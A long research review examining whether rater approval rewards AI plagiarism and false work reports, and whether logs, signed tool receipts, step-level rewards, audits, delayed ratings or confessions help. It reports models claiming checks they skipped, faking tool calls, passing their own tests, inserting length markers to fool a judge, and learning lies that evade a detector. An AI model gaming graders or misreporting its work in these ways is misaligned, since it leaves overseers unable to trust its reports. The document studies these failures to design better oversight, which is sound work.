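In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) describe a study they published the year before, in which language technology experts scored research proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The experts rated the AI proposals significantly more novel than those by human researchers.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents, told them to presume copying, and had them search for the sources. The experts rated the documents on a five-point scale. The top score meant that the proposed method matched an existing one step for step, and the next meant that a significant part of it came from earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism. The lower scores were for partial overlap, slight resemblance and complete originality.

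Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed that the documents were plagiarised. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases that the experts had flagged but the authors hadn't confirmed, Gupta and Pruthi put the figure at 36%. Another 32% of the documents partly overlapped with earlier work, and only a small fraction were completely original. The plagiarised documents didn't acknowledge their sources.

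These results are compatible, because a proposal can seem new to an expert who hasn't read the paper it came from. Novelty, like dolphin-safe fishing, is hard to judge because it isn't visible in the product. Confirming that a proposal is new means searching everything that other people have written. The experts who scored novelty could search online for related work, but their task was to give a score, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts were asked only to find the source.

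But the comparison doesn't show that copying explains why the AI proposals scored higher. Gupta and Pruthi included no human-written documents, and human researchers also reinvent old methods, sometimes without knowing it. If experts had searched as hard for the sources of the human proposals, they might have found sources for a similar share of them.

The 24% is also imprecise. Even if the 50 documents were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Gupta and Pruthi recruited their experts by convenience. People who expect copying may also see it in a loose resemblance. Checking with the source authors guards against this imperfectly, since authors have some interest in finding that others have used their work. But the experts could report only the sources they found, so they may have missed some.

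### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si and colleagues went on to test whether the AI proposals were as good as they looked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers a proposal written by either an expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10:

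| | Human idea, proposal | Human idea, finished paper | AI idea, proposal | AI idea, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference isn't statistically significant.

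An idea can look effective on paper and then fail, but the fall in novelty is more surprising because the core methods hadn't changed. One possible reason is that a finished paper compares its method with existing ones, which makes an old idea easier to recognise. Si and colleagues didn't look for copying, so this is a guess. Still, the result suggests that the AI's lead in novelty depended partly on how little information the first reviewers had.

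### Do automated judges do better?

Gupta and Pruthi found that automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for checking whether work is original, though a developer would find them far cheaper than paying experts. The AI-written documents they studied had already passed the detectors built into the systems that produced them. A detector that looks for matching wording will miss a borrowed method if the model describes it in new words.

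Many systems that generate research ideas use a language model to judge novelty instead. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They selected highly rated submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, that reviewers had praised for originality. They paired each with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced in one attempt, without looking anything up, and asked each judge to choose the more novel of the two.

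Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the conference paper was always the right answer. That is a strong assumption, but a computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing their origin agreed with it every time, including on the 25 pairs that the study's strongest judge had got wrong.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the results. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the sentence about reviewers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability matters even if the assumed answers were wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

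Letting the judge read related papers helped only some models, and by at most 16 points. One judge correctly called an idea novel when working from memory, but dismissed it as a combination of existing parts after reading separate papers on each of its two ingredients. Sternlicht and colleagues also built a judge from a newer model with unlimited web search. It scored 11 points lower and cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which read only five abstracts.

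These judges measure novelty rather than plagiarism, and an idea can be unoriginal without being copied from any particular paper. But a developer who used such a judge as a reward would be training the model on verdicts that could depend on a single sentence in the judge's prompt.

Software traces sources better when it is given documents known to have them. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four language models merged scientific papers, two to four at a time, into new ones. Six teams then tried to find the sources among 100,000 articles. On the main set of 200 documents, the winning system placed an average of 85% of the sources in its top ten results. It searched for one sentence at a time, which worked better than using longer passages. An ordinary keyword search found 58%, probably because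 paraphrasing tends to leave technical terms unchanged.

These results are impressive, but the task was easier than catching plagiarism in practice. Greiner-Petter and colleagues selected the 200 documents partly because they still contained traces of their sources. They also made a second set without this selection, and weren't sure that every document in it contained enough source material to count as plagiarism. Every document in the competition had hidden sources, so the results don't show how often these systems would flag an honest author's work.

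Detecting a problem also achieves little if it doesn't lower the score. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave AI reviewers papers with results that another AI had made up. The reviewers often recommended accepting them, even after raising concerns about their integrity. These papers were fabricated rather than plagiarised, but a reviewer could similarly notice a borrowed method and still give a high score, and training on that score would reward the borrowing.

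### Readers who prefer the imitation

People may reward imitation directly if they like the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The team gave three AI models the same instructions and the same 20 sample excerpts from each author. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

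The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the passage they thought was closer to the author's style, or the one they thought was better written. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
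| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. They give the 74% as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages for the prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios using the same definition.

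The model was fine-tuned on the complete works, while the human imitators got only 20 excerpts. This makes the contest an odd way to compare human and machine skill, though the readers' preference is still real. The two AI conditions also covered different sets of authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole improvement.

The fine-tuned model imitated the authors' style rather than simply reciting their books. Chakrabarty and colleagues left the passages that people had to imitate out of its training data and checked that its output didn't repeat the authors' sentences. Imitating style isn't plagiarism, and the readers judging style had been asked to reward it. But Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that training models this way, on one author's novels, could also make them reproduce long passages from other authors' books.

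These models were fine-tuned only on books, not on readers' choices. The experiment shows that a developer who collected such choices for training would probably be rewarding close imitation. It doesn't show what a model would learn from them, or whether it would also copy ideas or wording.

### Does approval cause the copying?

A language model can copy text before anyone has rated its answers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and a model that has memorised a passage predicts it perfectly. Plagiarism by a finished model is therefore weak evidence that approval-based training encourages it.

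In theory, approval-based training could make copying more or less common. If copied and original answers get equal ratings, ideal training leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model copies in 2% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.1. If raters score copied answers 0.2 higher, perhaps because good writers wrote the originals, the share of copied answers rises to about 13%. If raters recognise the copying and score those answers 0.2 lower, the share falls to about 0.3%.

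The best evidence on word-for-word copying comes from Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, who tested one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at successive stages of training. They gave it the beginning of a passage from the web or a book and counted how often its continuation matched more than half of the real one. They also had it write stories, poems and speeches, and measured what share of the 11-token strings in them appeared in a large collection of existing text. (A token is a word or part of one.)

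| Stage of training | Web passages | Book passages | Overlap in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 33.4% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| After training on example answers | 22.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| After preference training and reinforcement learning | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Copying fell at both stages. Most of the fall for books came from training on example answers, while most of the fall in creative writing came with preference training and reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that approval always makes models copy more. But the evidence covers only one family of models, and the last row combines two kinds of training. A model that had learned to reword its sources would also do well on these tests.

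Chen and colleagues' remedy illustrates that last problem. They trained models to prefer a paraphrase of a memorised passage to the passage itself. Applied to the fully trained model, this cut the overlap in creative writing from 8.7% to 5.5%. It also made the model much worse at reciting famous texts on request, although a version with adjustable instructions largely avoided this. The preferred paraphrase kept the original's meaning but didn't have to credit the source, so the training could replace verbatim copying with uncredited reuse of ideas, which is harder to detect. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

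An earlier study, *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), found the opposite trend. It compared GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo models before and after RLHF, using a Creativity Index that falls when more of a text matches writing on the web. After RLHF, the index was 30.1% lower when it counted only exact matches, and 8.9% lower when it also counted passages with similar meanings. The researchers speculate that the models had learned styles that people prefer.

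The two studies may be measuring different things. According to Chen and colleagues, the Creativity Index averages over strings of 5 to 11 tokens, while their own overlap figure uses only strings of 11. A model that picks up stock phrases such as "it is important to note that" will have more short matches without copying anybody's work. The studies also used different models, and neither shows whether the matching text should have been credited.

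A model that rarely copies text after training may still have that text memorised. Liu and colleagues compared a pretrained Llama model with its instruction-tuned version. The pretrained model readily reproduced books and the tuned one hardly did, but further training on novels brought most of the copying back, so instruction tuning had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied a small Google model that completes computer programs. Most examples that the model had memorised before RLHF stayed memorised afterwards. The model seldom memorised the examples used to train the reward model, presumably because a reward model passes on only a score and not the text behind it. Training directly on people's preferences, without a reward model, carried a higher risk of memorisation.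 The study looked at whether models repeat code from their training data, and didn't test whether approval makes a model more likely to use other people's ideas.

No experiment seems to show that approval-based training increases plagiarism. Results on verbatim copying conflict, and most of the comparisons mix training on approval with other training. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found reuse of ideas, but nobody seems to have tested for it by comparing a model before and after training on approval.

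That comparison is difficult because developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. Mossel points out that the same proof could be evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism, depending on whether the training data contained something very like it. A single model may well reason its way to one result and repeat another. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception, but even a search of their public data might miss an idea that appears in different words or another language.

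To distinguish copying from independent discovery, researchers could write several hundred papers, each describing an unusual but workable method, and add them to the training data of one copy of an open model but not another. If only the copy trained on the papers proposed their methods, independent discovery would be an unlikely explanation. Pappu and colleagues used a similar control, counting an example as memorised only if a model that hadn't trained on it failed to produce it.

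The researchers would then train further versions of both copies on experts' ratings of research proposals. Some experts would score the proposals just by reading them, and others would be told to search for sources first. Every version would have a search tool that could find the planted papers, so it could credit any it used. If approval encourages plagiarism, training on the first group's scores should make the copy that had read the papers use the planted methods without credit more often. Training on the second group's scores should increase this less, or reduce it.

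Detecting a rise from 24% to 36% with reasonable confidence would take about 230 proposals from each version, more than four times as many documents as Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined in total. But the researchers would know every planted method, so they could check the proposals against a list instead of searching the literature.

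## Does it help to show raters the process?

Showing raters how a system worked may do little by itself, just as letting car owners see the repair did little by itself in the repair market. But it may help a rater who wants to know whether the system opened the laboratory records. That rater is more like the tuna buyer, who knows what she wants and lacks only evidence.

The most direct test is in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which studied two AI systems that carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the finished paper. A language model tried to detect four kinds of bad practice in their work, such as choosing which experiments to report after seeing the test results. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when also given the logs and code. The papers left out some of the evidence entirely.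 For example, both systems sometimes made up a dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the paper.

That is a large gain, but the auditor was a machine looking for known problems. A paid rater with ten minutes might learn much less from the same logs.

### What each kind of record proves

*AgentSpy* (2026) points out that the smallest unit in a tool log is a single action. If a system runs one script to process forty laboratory sheets, the log shows that the script ran but may not show which sheets it opened.

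Logs can also be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a safeguard in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call. Each receipt lists the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and short codes computed from the input and output. If anyone alters the input or output, its code no longer matches. The model never has the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a search that didn't happen. If the pharmacist's assistant claims to have searched three databases but has receipts for only one, she knows the claim is unsupported. Even with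 receipts for all three, she wouldn't know whether it chose sensible search terms.

A saved copy of a web page proves what the page contained, and linking a sentence to that copy lets any reader who can open it compare the two. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, calls this a receipt because a third party can verify it, whereas a citation is only the model's assertion that a source supports the sentence.

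Even a sentence that seems to match its source can be wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The supporting document correctly states that the novel came out in 1949. An answer based on it gives 1949 as the year he wrote the book, but he wrote it in 1948.

Rerunning code can confirm that a program produces a certain number from a certain input, but not that the input was right. A program that averages the nitrate readings for the wrong town will give the same average every time. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that when a wrong but correctly formatted input reached a tool, agents failed two-thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved.

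Reasoning traces are the weakest of these records. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) notes that nobody can verify that the answer depended on the written reasoning. That reasoning can also be incomplete, and rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make the reasoning less informative. A trace is more useful for deciding which part of the log to check than for proving that the model did the work.

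### Comparing reports with records

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as touched if the model received even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file untouched. The model explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in about a fifth.

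Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file and 77% for runs that admitted a gap. A reward for defects found would therefore have favoured the false claims over the honest admissions. Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to be demanding, so the rates probably don't apply to ordinary work.

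In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from AI agents' conversations with real developers against the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 13 misstated what the agent had done, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". Every action in its log was genuine, but it had sent the result to the wrong place. This collection probably underrepresents false accounts of the process, because a user is more likely to notice software that doesn't work than a check that never happened.

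Having the log isn't enough if the reader doesn't know what to look for. When Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. A detector built on the same model, with guidance based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found, caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. However, the records didn't contain enough information to settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues started with.

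In a September 2026 audit, Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents. Each answer had to include a confidence score and a list of the files used as evidence. The models gave a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers (about half under a provisional rescoring), so a confident tone can't replace evidence that someone can check.

Sánchez also reports that while he was preparing the paper with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the study, including that the study didn't test long chains of reasoning. He found the errors by checking the source documents. This is a single case in a small company's report, and the audit didn't test whether requiring receipts makes a model's answers more accurate or honest.

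### Rewarding each step

A developer who has a record still needs to turn it into a reward. Smyth and colleagues distinguish what a grader can see from how detailed its feedback is. A grader can read the whole log and return one score, or score every sentence of a report without seeing the log. Process supervision, which scores each step, covers hidden work only if the scored steps include it.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a model write solutions to mathematics problems with one step per line. People labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scores a new solution by multiplying together its estimates $p_t$ that each of the $T$ steps is correct:

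$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the solution's score falls to 0.25, and the developer can see which step caused the drop. But forty steps at 0.98 give only 0.45, so a long, careful solution can score lower than a short one.

Lightman and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of many solutions. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On about 230 newer exam questions in science and mathematics, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. However, these percentages include any right answers reached through faulty reasoning.

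An earlier study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), measured the reasoning separately from the final answer. One version of a model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
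|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human step-by-step solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions gave almost equally accurate answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the difference in reasoning. The last column is imprecise, though, because the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model that could read the whole solution but learned only from whether the final answer was right. Its judgments of individual steps agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. It had apparently learned to check the steps without anyone labelling them. What a grader can see may therefore matter more than how detailed its feedback is, at least in mathematics, where a faulty step usually leads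 to a wrong answer. This may not hold for reports, where a skipped check often has no visible effect.

### Is scoring the whole run harder to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that it isn't, statistically speaking. Their main result concerns a fixed collection of $n$ recorded runs, each with a total reward

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

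Here $r^*$ is the true value of taking action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The developer looks for step values that add up to the observed totals. The resulting error in estimating how good a new policy is grows no faster than

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. $C$ is large if the new policy often does things that were rare in the recorded runs. "Not harder" leaves room for a substantial cost, because this bound allows ten times as many steps to require a thousand times as many runs.

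The more important condition is that the total must include the true value of every step. Suppose opening the laboratory records is worth 0.3 and writing clearly is worth 0.5. If raters give 0.8 to runs that do both and 0.5 to runs that only write clearly, the developer can infer that opening the records is worth 0.3. But if raters see only the text and give both kinds of run the same score, the inferred value of opening the records is zero, however many runs the developer collects. The theorem therefore doesn't justify hiding the process from raters.

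The result also depends on having suitable recorded runs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that has to explore and collect its own data. It gives an efficient method for many such problems, but also constructs a two-step problem where scoring only whole runs is much less efficient than giving feedback on each step. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function, rather than roughly with $d^2$.

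### Checkers that can be fooled

Mathematical proofs suit process supervision because the steps are the product. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to score written proofs and used its scores to train another to write them. The writer also had to assess its own proof. If the format is right, its reward is

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

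A worthless proof that the writer accurately describes as worthless earns 0.24, while one that it calls perfect earns nothing.

The checker could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it had invented the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues added another model to check whether the flaws were real, and the average quality score of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This increase is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the model that measured it also supplied part of the training reward.

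*VeriGate* (2026) warns more generally that a model trained on learned step scores can exploit quirks in the scorer without reasoning any better. Scorers for everyday questions are also still fairly weak. Ma and colleagues tested whether their reward models could pick out the worst of several answers. The one trained on whole answers succeeded 32% of the time, and the one trained on sentence labels 35%. Their best version, which compares each sentence with its sources before judging whether it is true, reached 37%.

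### Objections to showing the process

Raters may not open the record, just as most people in the citation experiment never checked where a citation led. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that some runs involve several agents or parallel branches, so even a rater who opens the record may struggle to work out what happened. Software can do most of the reading and show the rater a line such as "opened 12 of 40 laboratory sheets" beside the claim it contradicts.

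Raters don't need to catch every false claim either. In the earlier example with missing sheets, a claim of success scored 1.0 and an admitted gap scored 0.6, while the true value of a false claim was $-0.5$. If raters catch a share $q$ of false claims and score those at their true value, a false claim scores $1 - 1.5q$ on average. That is less than the score for admitting the gap once $q$ exceeds about 27%, even without any extra penalty after an audit.

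Another objection is that raters can see what a system did without knowing what the task required. The car owner had this problem, and it also applies to the agent that passed 225 tests and sent its work to the wrong place. The best reply is that an expert can list the required steps beforehand, as the hospital's drug committee did when it named three databases. Raters then need only compare the log with the list. The objection still holds for tasks where no expert can say in advance what good work involves.

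Judging steps also takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a less laborious method, in which a computer continues the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. That works for mathematics, but if success means a rater's approval, an invented nitrate figure could get a high score because the reports that follow from it are so complete.

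A rater who expects one method may mark down a good but unfamiliar one. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the final answer but no model solution, to avoid favouring one method. Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete test exists, and the process otherwise. For a computer chip's layout, a developer can measure power use and area, whereas judging each design decision would take an expert. A compromise for other work is to require only the steps that matter and leave the rest open.

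### Where it changes the incentive

Showing the process should help most when a report makes a specific claim that raters can check against a log, such as "I read every file" or "I ran the tests". If the log is trustworthy and raters check it, a system can no longer earn the full score just by claiming to have done the work, and doing the work becomes the more reliable way to earn it.

Showing raters the process should help much less with plagiarism. A log would reveal whether the assistant opened the doctoral student's thesis during the task, but not whether it remembered her argument from training. A log also adds little for an analysis whose quality depends on judgment, or for a computer-checked proof, where the outcome can be tested in full.

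None of these studies tested the predictions directly by training one copy of a model on raters who saw the log and another on raters who didn't, then comparing their false claims. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Without a version that skipped this training, nobody can tell whether the training failed or whether the rate would have been higher without it.

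## Can later checks and penalties reward honest work?

Alternatively, raters could score finished reports as usual. Someone would check some of the reports later, and the developer would take back reward for false claims. This resembles liability, the most successful safeguard in the repair market, because the reward depends on whether the claims turn out to be true.

### How many reports need an audit?

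In the earlier example, some towns' laboratory sheets are missing. A false claim to have checked every figure scores 1.0, and an honest admission scores 0.6. Suppose an auditor examines a random share $a$ of the reports, recognises a share $d$ of the false claims among them, and deducts a penalty $P$ for each one. A false claim then earns $1 - adP$ on average, so honesty pays when

$$a\,d\,P > 0.4$$

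With a penalty of 2, an auditor who catches every false claim has to examine more than 20% of reports, and one who catches half has to examine more than 40%. A penalty of 0.4 doesn't work at any audit rate, because even a liar who is caught gets 0.6, the same as an honest system.

Skipping the checks is easier to deter than lying about the hard cases. A system that never checks anything makes a false claim in every report, not just in the 30% with missing sheets. After the deduction for time it earned 1.00, compared with 0.86 for honest work, so honest work scores higher once $adP$ exceeds 0.14. With a penalty of 2 and a perfect auditor, auditing just over 7% of reports is enough.

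Auditors also make false accusations. If they condemn a share $f$ of the true claims they audit, a true claim earns $1 - afP$ on average. The smallest penalty that deters lying lowers this average reward by $0.4f/d$. If auditors catch half of the false claims they audit and condemn 5% of the true ones, the reduction is 0.04, which seems tolerable. But if $f$ were as high as $d$, a true claim of success would earn no more than an admitted failure, and the model would gain nothing by finishing its checks.

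The average doesn't show how many honest reports get punished. Suppose training has gone well and only 2% of claims are false. Out of 1,000 audited claims, the same auditor catches 10 of the 20 false ones and wrongly penalizes 49 of the 980 true ones, so 83% of the penalties fall on honest work. Requiring a second, independent auditor to agree would cut false accusations from 5% to 0.25% of true claims, but it would also cut detection from 50% to 25% of false claims. With a penalty of 2, the developer would then have to audit more than 80% of reports.

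### What happened when researchers audited models

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a small model that writes programs. A program that passes a basic test earns 3.5 points, and one that runs but fails earns 0.5. The model can cheat by supplying its own test, which the grader then runs. The audit uses a stronger test that catches this, and a caught cheat earns −2.5. Cheating therefore gains 3 points over honest failure and getting caught loses 6, so by the formula random audits should work only if they cover more than half of the passing programs.

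The researchers audited a random sample of a third of the programs. Cheating appeared in about a quarter of all programs at the start and in between 36% and 56% by the end, depending on the run and on how they drew the sample. Without audits, it reached 53%.

Choosing the audits carefully worked much better. The training method generates 16 answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a cheat is reinforced most when few other answers in its group pass. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passing answers brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. It also needed about half as many audits, because the audit budget was a share of the passing programs, and fewer programs passed once the cheating stopped. The formula assumes that every false claim is equally likely to be audited and has the same effect on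 training, but neither assumption held here.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of what to audit. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46% when a caught cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, but cheating fell to 0.04% with the full penalty. With the weaker penalty, even auditing every passing program left between 1% and 21% cheating across three runs.

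Li and colleagues show why a developer can't always save money by auditing very few reports and punishing cheating very heavily. Many training methods divide rewards by their spread within a group of outputs, and one enormous penalty also increases that spread, which limits the penalty's effect. The penalty also makes any undetected cheats in the same group look good by comparison. In a second task, without that division, random audits with scaled-up penalties suppressed cheating, but the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with targeted audits. These experiments used small models, short training runs and an auditor assumed to be reliable, and the cheating was in the programs rather than in reports about them.

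Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that looking for warning signs in the scores can't, in general, replace audits, even though it would cost even less. If a grader approves the same answers in a world where they are all correct and in a world where some are wrong, training produces the same record in both, so nobody can use that record to tell which world they are in.

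The researchers also trained a very small model to replace digits in a sequence by fixed rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the grader approved 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers corrected the training updates using accurate audits of a random quarter of the approved answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

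### Can a model learn to fool the auditor?

The formula assumes a fixed detection rate, but training might favour whichever lies the auditor misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie. Since the detector checked every answer, the formula implies that honesty has the higher expected reward once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

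In practice the detector had to catch far more lies. When the training method let models try out their own answers, they lied more than 85% of the time if the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and nearly all of their lies went undetected. The models became honest when the detection rate was high enough, or when the developer penalised drift from the starting model more heavily. With a weak drift penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and in the most extreme case they all followed one template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

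Training instead on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had less chance to find deceptive answers that the detector missed. Making the detector more sensitive also reduces deception, but it wrongly flags honest answers more often.

So the worry about concealment is justified, though concealment isn't inevitable. Concealment should be a less serious problem for claims that an outside record can settle. For example, if a model says it requested the laboratory sheets, a log it can't edit will show whether it did, even if the model has learned wording that fools a lie detector.

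### Waiting for the consequences

A developer can also delay the rating until the user knows how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the assistant knows each product's features and the customer doesn't. A larger language model played the customers. In the usual arrangement, the customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. In the delayed version, the customer decided what to buy and then learned whether the product had the required feature before rating the assistant.

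The researchers scored the true value of each customer's outcome as −1 if the product lacked the feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and delayed ratings, but true value fell below zero with immediate ratings and rose with delayed ones.

They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other:

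| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The benefit of delayed ratings also seemed to carry over to other tasks. The assistant was trained only in the shop, but its score on a general test of hallucination rose from 0.44 before training with delayed ratings to 0.50 after.

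Training used simulated outcomes, which avoids waiting for real ones and spares customers from bad purchases. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can be inaccurate as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, because then the assistant can't raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic.

That works in the shop because the simulator can look up whether the television has 8K resolution. For the report on the town's wells, it would need the true nitrate levels, and if the developer had those, the report would be unnecessary. Delayed ratings also reward results rather than process, so invented figures that happened to be right would still get the top rating.

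### Paying separately for a confession

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a model did is to ask it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

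In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If a model misbehaved in 20% of all cases, for example, the same figure would mean that it failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

The most informative experiment used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were the wrong length, which increasingly fooled the judge. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

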